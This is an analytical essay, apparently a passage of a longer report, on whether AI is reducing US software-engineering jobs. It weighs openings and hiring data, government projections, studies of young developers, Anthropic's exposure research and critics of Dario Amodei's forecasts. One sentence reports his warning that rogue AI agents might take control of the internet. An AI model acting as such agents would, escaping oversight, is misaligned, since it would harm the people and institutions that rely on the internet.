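The latest official figures are for October 2026 and cover the whole US economy. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reports that employers had 214,000 more openings than in September. Finance and insurance gained 162,000 and professional and business services gained 108,000, so openings in the rest of the economy fell by about 56,000. The growth was in white-collar fields that seem especially vulnerable to AI, but the rate of hiring didn't change. The figures also group jobs by industry, so they don't separate programmers from the accountants and lawyers in the same sectors.

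*State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) gives figures for engineers specifically, from two private datasets. One tracks openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide. The number of open engineering jobs at these companies grew 29 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025, but only 2.5 percent in the year to November 2026, and it was lower in November than in March. According to the other dataset, which tracks people's job changes, US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, compared with 239,000 at the 2022 peak. Hiring has fallen every year since 2022.

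Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen 44 percent while hires have fallen 17 percent. Rachitsky concludes that great engineers are getting harder to find. Another possibility is that employers have become slower or more selective. A company that opens 100 jobs a month and fills each within a month has about 100 listed at any time. If it opens only 80 a month but takes two months to fill each one, it has about 160 listed. If Rachitsky's two datasets covered the same jobs, the average opening would now stay listed about 73 percent longer than in January 2024. But the openings data is global and the hires data is American, so some of the new openings may be abroad. For an engineer seeking work in the United States, the number of hires is the better guide.

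Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found a stronger recovery over a different period. US postings for software developers rose almost 15 percent between the launch of Claude Code in late February 2025 and June 2026, while postings for all jobs fell 7 percent. Software postings were still 27.5 percent below their February 2020 level.

The trend in job postings depends heavily on the starting date. The occupations most exposed to AI lost the most postings between May 2022 and May 2026, but they generally gained the most in the last year of that period. Svenja Gudell, Indeed's chief economist, was referring to that last year when she said, according to Fortune (2026), that the most exposed sectors were "seeing the most growth" in demand. In April 2026, more than 47 percent of software postings on Indeed mentioned AI.

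Indeed Hiring Lab also reports that senior jobs accounted for 71 percent of the increase in software postings in the year to May 2026. That is close to the senior share of all software postings in early 2026, which a July report by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) put at 69.3 percent, compared with about 14 percent across all occupations. If both reports define "senior" in the same way, the recovery barely changed the senior share. Software was already a hard field for beginners to enter, and these figures don't show that it got much harder during that year.

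According to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026), GitHub reported in October that AI agents were involved in one in three pull requests, up from fewer than one in ten a year earlier. Openings for engineers have so far neither collapsed nor boomed as agents have spread.

### The official projection of 17 percent growth

A much-quoted US government projection has the number of software developers growing 17 percent from 2023 to 2033. It is poor evidence about AI's effect on developer jobs, partly because it starts before Claude Code existed. The other reason is that the careers site Vault attributes the expected growth mainly to demand for new software, including software for AI and robotics, and its explanation does not cover AI doing developers' work.

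The projection is also out of date. The next edition, for 2024 to 2034, projected a 16 percent rise in the number of developers, from 1,693,800 to 1,961,400, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects 10 percent growth from 2025 to 2035 for developers, quality assurance analysts and testers combined.

For developers alone, the current government projection is 17,470 new jobs a year, according to Wagedex, a site that republishes the official data. That is about a third fewer than the 26,760 implied by the previous edition. The current projection includes about 95,300 openings a year, 82 percent of them to replace people who leave the occupation. The prospects of someone entering the field therefore depend much more on whether employers replace people who leave than on how fast the occupation grows.

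The Bureau of Labor Statistics does consider AI. Its *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* projects that employment will decline among customer service representatives, procurement clerks and several other groups. But Anthropic's Massenkoff and McCrory point out that the government's past forecasts, though right about the direction, were little more accurate than extending earlier trends in a straight line. Such a forecast would miss the sudden break in the trend that Amodei expects.

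### Young developers

Tech Times UK cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 percent from 2024. Across fields exposed to AI, employment fell 16 percent in that age group but grew in most older groups.

The best-known research on this question is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. It uses records from ADP, which processes payrolls for other employers. Payroll records cover people who are actually being paid, so they avoid the problems with job listings. According to Massenkoff and McCrory's summary, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 6 to 16 percent, mainly because employers hired fewer of them rather than because more left.

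A fall in hiring can shrink this age group quickly even if nobody loses a job. If a company has 100 developers aged 22 to 25, spread evenly across the four ages, 25 of them turn 26 each year. Hiring 25 new 22-year-olds a year keeps the group the same size. If the company hires only 15 a year, the group shrinks to 90 after one year and 80 after two. A 40 percent cut in hiring can therefore reduce employment in the group by 20 percent within two years.

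SignalFire gives the main alternative to an AI explanation, which is that companies over-hired while interest rates were low and made cuts afterwards. The timing supports this for the early part of the decline, since Indeed Hiring Lab notes that vacancies in occupations exposed to AI were already falling before ChatGPT's release.

Interest rates and over-hiring explain the later figures less well. They should have hurt young developers most in 2022 and 2023, yet young developers' employment kept falling after 2024, even as software postings began to recover. This makes AI a more plausible cause of the recent losses, but employers with plenty of experienced applicants might also have passed over beginners even without AI. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that the Stanford researchers leave open how much of the decline AI caused.

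### Exposure to AI and unemployment

In their March 2026 paper, Massenkoff and McCrory looked for signs that people in exposed occupations were losing work. Their measure, observed exposure, starts from the tasks in an occupation that a language model could in theory make at least twice as fast, with extra software if necessary. It then counts the tasks that people already use Claude for enough at work. Tasks that Claude automates get full weight, and tasks that a person works on with Claude get half. The final score weights each task by the time it takes.

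Suppose an employee spends half the week on a task that Claude automates, 30 percent on one done together with Claude, which counts half, and 20 percent on meetings. Observed exposure is then 0.5 + 0.15 + 0, or 65 percent. A task counts as covered once Claude is used for it enough, even if many programmers still do it by hand, so the 75 percent for computer programmers doesn't mean that Claude does three quarters of their work. Official statistics also count programmers separately from software developers, whose job includes more design. Across all computing and mathematical occupations, coverage was only 33 percent, although models could in theory speed up 94 percent of the tasks.

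Massenkoff and McCrory used a large government household survey to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 percent who had no exposure. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The method can detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have detected a doubling of the exposed group's unemployment from 3 to 6 percent but could have missed a rise to 3.5 percent.

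Unemployment is also a poor measure for beginners. A graduate who has never worked has no occupation in the survey, and someone who goes back to university doesn't count as unemployed. Massenkoff and McCrory also measured how often workers aged 22 to 25 started new jobs. About 20 in every 1,000 started one in an unexposed occupation each month, and that rate held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about 5 in every 1,000 from 2024.

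Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, young workers started jobs in exposed occupations 14 percent less often than in 2022. The result is only just statistically significant, so chance is a real possibility. Workers over 25 showed no such fall, which makes a general slump a less likely explanation. But some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs or found work elsewhere, and surveys often record job changes inaccurately. Anthropic corrected the paper's chart of these rates on 8 March, according to TechInformed, because the labels for the two groups were reversed.

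Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 McCrory used newer government data and still found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates. Overall unemployment was 4.2 percent in June. He did see weaker hiring of young people in highly exposed jobs over the previous year. Both findings can be true, because exposed occupations can become harder to enter without the people already in them losing their jobs.

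Brookings, an American think tank, also found no disruption across the economy, but acknowledged that its method might miss "a small fire starting on the stove". Software developers are a small part of the US workforce, so the method could easily miss a serious problem for beginners in that occupation.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

US employers laid off or discharged 1 percent of their workers in October 2026, which Irwin describes as near a historic low. With roughly 160 million jobs in the economy, that is about 1.6 million people a month. If AI caused 8,000 of those job losses each month, that would be only half a percent of the total. The low rate rules out widespread AI layoffs, but not serious cuts at particular companies.

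Some employers increasingly cite AI as a reason for layoffs. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) reports that business leaders and labor economists are skeptical of this explanation. Some of the cuts seem to free up money for investment in AI, while others reverse pandemic over-hiring. Executives also have good reason to prefer the AI explanation, since investors would rather hear about automation than about a hiring mistake.

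If a company lays off programmers to pay for data centers, AI is in one sense the cause, but the layoffs are not evidence that AI can do the programmers' work. Amazon is an example of how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a company is cutting jobs to fund AI or because AI can do the work. According to headlines in Tech Times UK, by October 2026 Amazon was cutting corporate jobs while planning to spend $220 billion on AI and inviting former employees back for AI jobs.

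SIEPR reports that human resources executives see clearer effects elsewhere, with companies combining several jobs into one and avoiding hiring for jobs where AI can do many of the tasks.

### Anthropic's customers

In Anthropic's *Working with AI*, published on 23 November 2026, Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory describe the same pattern at companies that use Claude. They conducted 66 interviews at 58 US companies, ranging from AI startups to law firms and trucking companies. About two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, according to Neely, while ten were hiring more, mainly to introduce AI tools. Only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position.

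Most of the reductions were at companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. If software employers generally stopped replacing people who resign, the official projection of openings for developers would be far too high, because most of the projected openings are replacements.

One company planned to hire over 90 percent fewer document reviewers after it introduced an AI agent to check documents against its rules. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts because executives could now use AI to query its databases themselves. According to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, one startup said it would need four times as many employees without AI.

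Nine companies also cut back on outsourcing, including software development. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many of the cuts affected contractors abroad. When an American company stops paying programmers abroad, US employment figures don't change, even though the company now pays fewer people to write software.

Not all the software these companies built with AI took work away from engineers. Faisal reports that 80 percent of about 100 examples automated tasks people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets, and only 20 percent replaced existing software. Much of the software was probably software that nobody would have paid a developer to write. Some companies also moved staff to work that had become a bottleneck, such as code review.

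The study can't show how common any of this is. Wilmers and his colleagues chose the companies for variety and say the sample isn't representative. All 58 use Claude, so companies that tried it and gave up are missing, and managers who chose to buy a product may give it too much credit. Anthropic also benefits from both main findings. Reduced hiring suggests to potential customers that Claude saves money, and the scarcity of layoffs reassures politicians and the public. Anonymity should have made the interviewees more candid, but they were still talking to their supplier.

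Even so, the customers' accounts fit the payroll records, which also point more to weaker hiring than to dismissals. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's technical hiring has also shifted away from juniors. However, few other employers are growing fast enough to offset such a shift.

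## What do critics say, and how has Anthropic answered?

Critics say that Amodei's forecasts contradict his company's hiring, that he keeps moving his deadlines, and that he uses alarm to sell Claude. Others, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think he is wrong about jobs. Anthropic has a good explanation for why it still hires engineers, but it has done less to answer the complaints about deadlines.

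### Why hire engineers at all?

Garg objected in India Today that Anthropic's actions didn't match its chief executive's words. Recruiting is expensive, so a company that expected models to do an engineer's whole job within a year should make do with its current engineers.

Two months before the April headlines, a user of X asked why Anthropic still needed engineers if Claude was writing effectively all the code for most of the company's products, as one of its executives had said. "Someone has to prompt the Claudes," Anthropic's Boris Cherny replied, in a post that Willison (2026) quoted on 14 February. He added that engineers also had to talk to customers, coordinate with other teams and decide what to build next. When another user questioned this logic, Cherny said that "Dario is talking about what's next", according to ITPro's *Claude Code creator Boris Cherny says software engineers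 are 'more important than ever'*.

Cherny's reply explains the hiring in February, but deciding what to build is part of the end-to-end job that Amodei thought models might do within a year. Cherny concedes this in his second remark. Later that month, Fortune reported that he expected "builder" to replace "software engineer" as a job title, a change he said would be "painful for a lot of people".

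Cherny has since told Platformer that there will be 100 times as many engineers as today, if "engineer" includes everyone who writes code or uses agents to write it. The United States has about 1.7 million software developers and roughly 160 million jobs, so a hundredfold increase there would make practically every worker an engineer. His forecast is therefore of little use for predicting how many people will make a living from software engineering.

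Amodei gave a franker answer in a Bloomberg interview published in June, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He said AI was making Anthropic's engineers more productive even though it wrote all or almost all of the code. But he was beginning to see that "there may be some people that it's not making more productive", because the AI did better without them. Demand was growing for engineers who also work with customers, and he admitted that not every software engineer would fit those jobs.

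New engineers also need to stay useful only long enough to recover what the company spends on them. Suppose an engineer earns $30,000 a month, near the middle of the advertised band, and produces nothing in the first two months. If recruiting and eventually dismissing the engineer costs another $120,000, the company has $180,000 to recover.

| Value of the engineer's work | Monthly gain after the first two months | Months from the first day until the hire pays off |
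|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times pay | $15,000 | 14 |
| 2 times pay | $30,000 | 8 |
| 3 times pay | $60,000 | 5 |

In late April 2026, three to nine months remained of the period Amodei had named at Davos. None of these hires would have made sense if he had been certain that engineers would be useless in three months. With nine months left, the company could still profit from engineers whose work was worth at least twice their pay.

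But Amodei was far from certain, which makes hiring much easier to justify. If the least valuable engineer in the table becomes useless after nine months, the company loses $75,000, and if the job lasts three years, it gains $330,000. Hiring pays on average unless the chance of the bad outcome is above 81 percent. Amodei had said only that models "might" do most or all of the work by then, and he thought engineers could move to other tasks. The hiring is therefore consistent with what he said, though it would not be if he had predicted, as headlines claimed, that AI would replace all engineers within a year.

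### Have the deadlines moved?

Some of the apparent delays come from people reposting old quotations, such as the September post that almost certainly repeated Amodei's Davos remark. His new forecast in September was on another subject. He warned that large numbers of rogue AI agents might take control of the internet, possibly within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*.

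Summaries can also make a prediction's deadline appear later. The site that published the Bloomberg transcript also has a shorter version, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), with a summary in which Amodei "still expects" half of entry-level white-collar jobs to go within one to five years. A reader counting from June 2026 would arrive at 2031, a year later than the original deadline. In the longer transcript, the interviewer, Emily Chang, brought up the number. When she asked whether it was still 50 percent, Amodei said he didn't know exactly but had "the same order of concern".

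The writer Fredrik deBoer complains more broadly that AI's promoters make dramatic predictions and then retreat to longer periods when someone presses them for a date, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). In February he offered a bet that unemployment would stay below 18 percent for three years. A public bet is a good way to hold forecasters to a date, but this one doesn't test Amodei's warning very well. If unemployment reached 12 percent in 2029, deBoer would win, and Amodei would also have been right that it could rise to between 10 and 20 percent by May 2030.

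The complaint is stronger against Amodei's forecast of AI that outperforms people at almost everything. In January 2026 he thought it might be one or two years away. In his June essay he called it likely if progress continued "for only a year or two longer". In the five months between these statements, the latest date moved back by five months, from January 2028 to June 2028. That is a small delay, and both statements were hedged. But if he still says "a year or two" in 2028, deBoer's description will fit him.

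Redwood Research makes a different and better-supported criticism, that Amodei called his 90 percent forecast "absolutely true" when it wasn't. He soon qualified this but never clearly corrected the record, and journalists understandably reported the first statement. Anthropic partly remedied this by later publishing a figure for merged code, which gave the public a number to check, though only after the forecast's deadline had passed.

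### Do the warnings sell Claude?

LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead AI research at Meta, advises people not to listen to chief executives on jobs. He told Axios in May that the executives have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and the forecast that half of entry-level office jobs could go may worry employees but suggest to employers that Claude could save them a lot of money. Investors may also pay more for a company whose product can replace salaries than for one that sells ordinary office software.

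Amodei told Bloomberg that "the idea that this is cheap marketing is itself cheap marketing," as quoted in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Job Risks Are Still Real*. He says he gives warnings so governments and companies can prepare, and he usually pairs them with proposals, some of which would cost Anthropic money. In June he suggested that taxes on "relevant companies" could help pay for a universal basic income, and in September he called for a slowdown in AI development.

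These proposals count against the idea that the warnings are only advertising, but they would burden Anthropic less than they might seem to. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) said it would support rules to manage the pace of job losses if disruption became severe, provided they applied to every company, so its rivals would have to slow down too. Kahn sensibly considered Amodei's January essay both sincere and partly a marketing message.

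In a post on X on 15 August, Amodei also denied having been too negative and said that social media clips made him sound gloomier than he was, according to Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*. He is partly right, since headlines did drop his hedges, but clips can't explain the tone of his January essay, in which he chose the words himself. He was more persuasive when he conceded that AI companies, including his own, "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

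The commercial explanation also fits almost anything Amodei might say, because both his warnings and his reassurances can look like sales talk. When he sounded more optimistic in May, CTV News noted that Anthropic and OpenAI would soon need investors to support their stock market listings.

The dates also don't fit a simple change of message for investors. A photo caption in Lichtenberg's article dates the Bloomberg interview to 30 April, five days before the appearance with Jamie Dimon that reporters took as a softening. In the interview, Amodei said he was "still pretty concerned" and also that AI was making people more productive. He seems to have held both views that week, and reporters emphasized a different one each time.

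A forecaster's motives are a good reason to check a forecast, but they don't show whether it is right. Readers can compare Amodei's dated forecasts about code with what happened, but his warnings of lasting job loss have no date or number, so his motives matter more in judging them.

### McCrory and Amodei

In July, about six weeks after Amodei had warned of "significant enduring job loss", Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, published an essay on X saying he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market. According to The AI Daily Brief's *Why AI Hasn't Increased Unemployment, According to Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that AI so far had the hallmarks of a "skill-biased, labor-augmenting technology", one that makes skilled people more productive without replacing them.

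Part of his evidence came from how people use Claude. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026) quotes him as saying that people have more successful interactions after six months of use, and that this would not happen "if AI was good enough on its own". People who know more about a subject also recover more often when Claude makes a mistake. This is good evidence that human skill still matters with today's models, but it can't show how long that will last.

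Most of the apparent conflict disappears once the two men's statements are sorted by period.

| Period | McCrory | Amodei | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | No significant effect on the labor market | AI is making people more productive | No |
| To July 2027 | No noticeable rise in unemployment because of AI | Large job losses possible from May 2026 | Only about the earliest dates |
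| To May 2030 | No forecast | Unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent | No |
| Long run | Some essential tasks may resist automation | AI will eventually take over the remaining tasks | Yes, in emphasis |

McCrory's one-year outlook still leaves less time for Amodei's warning to come true. If unemployment stayed at its June level of 4.2 percent until July 2027, it would have to rise by about 2 percentage points a year over the remaining 34 months to reach 10 percent, the low end of Amodei's range, and by 5.6 points a year to reach 20 percent, the high end.

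McCrory and Amodei differ most about the long run. McCrory thinks tasks that are hard or impossible to automate could limit how fast AI displaces people, even as models improve, while Amodei expects developers to remove such obstacles one by one. McCrory also concedes that the economy could change far more radically if AI begins to automate innovation itself. Unemployment figures from 2026 can't settle their disagreement.

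Anthropic's policy framework is compatible with both men's views. It plans for three scenarios: unemployment of about 5 percent, unemployment of about 10 percent, and something more severe. The company says it can't know which will happen. Chris Olah, another co-founder, publicly sided with Amodei in May. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) quotes him warning of "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale".

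Lichtenberg describes Anthropic as "publicly straddling two positions". That is uncomfortable for a company that wants politicians to act on its warnings, but Anthropic also deserves credit for publishing data that weakens its chief executive's case. Publishing the data didn't end suspicion about the company's motives. The technology commentator Robert Scoble welcomed McCrory's essay as Anthropic "doing marketing that isn't full of fear".

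### Is Amodei wrong about jobs?

In April, LeCun wrote that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect the labor market. Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026) says LeCun was attacking a forecast that up to half of all tech jobs would be lost, though Amodei had spoken of entry-level white-collar jobs. LeCun sees "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technologies, and recommends listening to economists.

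Economists mostly support LeCun about the present. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* finds that AI's effect on overall employment is probably small, though it may be part of the reason new graduates are struggling. Economists agree much less about the future. Anthropic's framework cites economic models whose predictions range from modest growth to a doubling of output while wages collapse. LeCun's comparison with earlier technologies is reasonable, but he assumes that AI won't learn the new tasks people move to, which is the point in dispute.

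Huang makes a more specific economic argument in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'* (Ma, 2026). He distinguishes a job's task, which for an engineer is coding, from its purpose, which is to solve problems and find new needs. He also rejects the assumption that the world needs a fixed amount of code, such as a billion lines a day, and says it needs a trillion.

If demand grew a thousandfold, the number of engineers would fall only if each could handle more than a thousand times as much code. Amodei has made the same argument about cheaper software, and it depends on customers wanting that much more of it. The distinction between task and purpose doesn't refute Amodei, because he expects models to take over the rest of the job too.

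Huang's claims about current hiring are weaker. He said at an Nvidia conference in 2026 that AI was "causing more software engineers to be hired", according to TechRadar. Job postings had risen, but US companies were hiring fewer than half as many software engineers as in 2022. Critics cited in TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses* (2026) point out that Huang also has a commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, and public fear could slow its sales.

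Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". This is better evidence about timing because he was correcting himself. It counts against the earliest part of Amodei's one-to-five-year range, but Altman has misjudged the pace before and could do so again.

Huang and LeCun argue that the warnings do harm whether or not they come true. Huang fears that they will put students off software engineering and leave the country short of engineers. LeCun says that some high school students have become depressed, though Angelo found no research measuring the effect. Amodei answers that honesty about risks is right in itself and damages public trust no more than ignoring them does. The timing matters for students because someone who started a four-year computer science degree in the fall of 2026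 will graduate in 2030, around Amodei's deadline for entry-level jobs.
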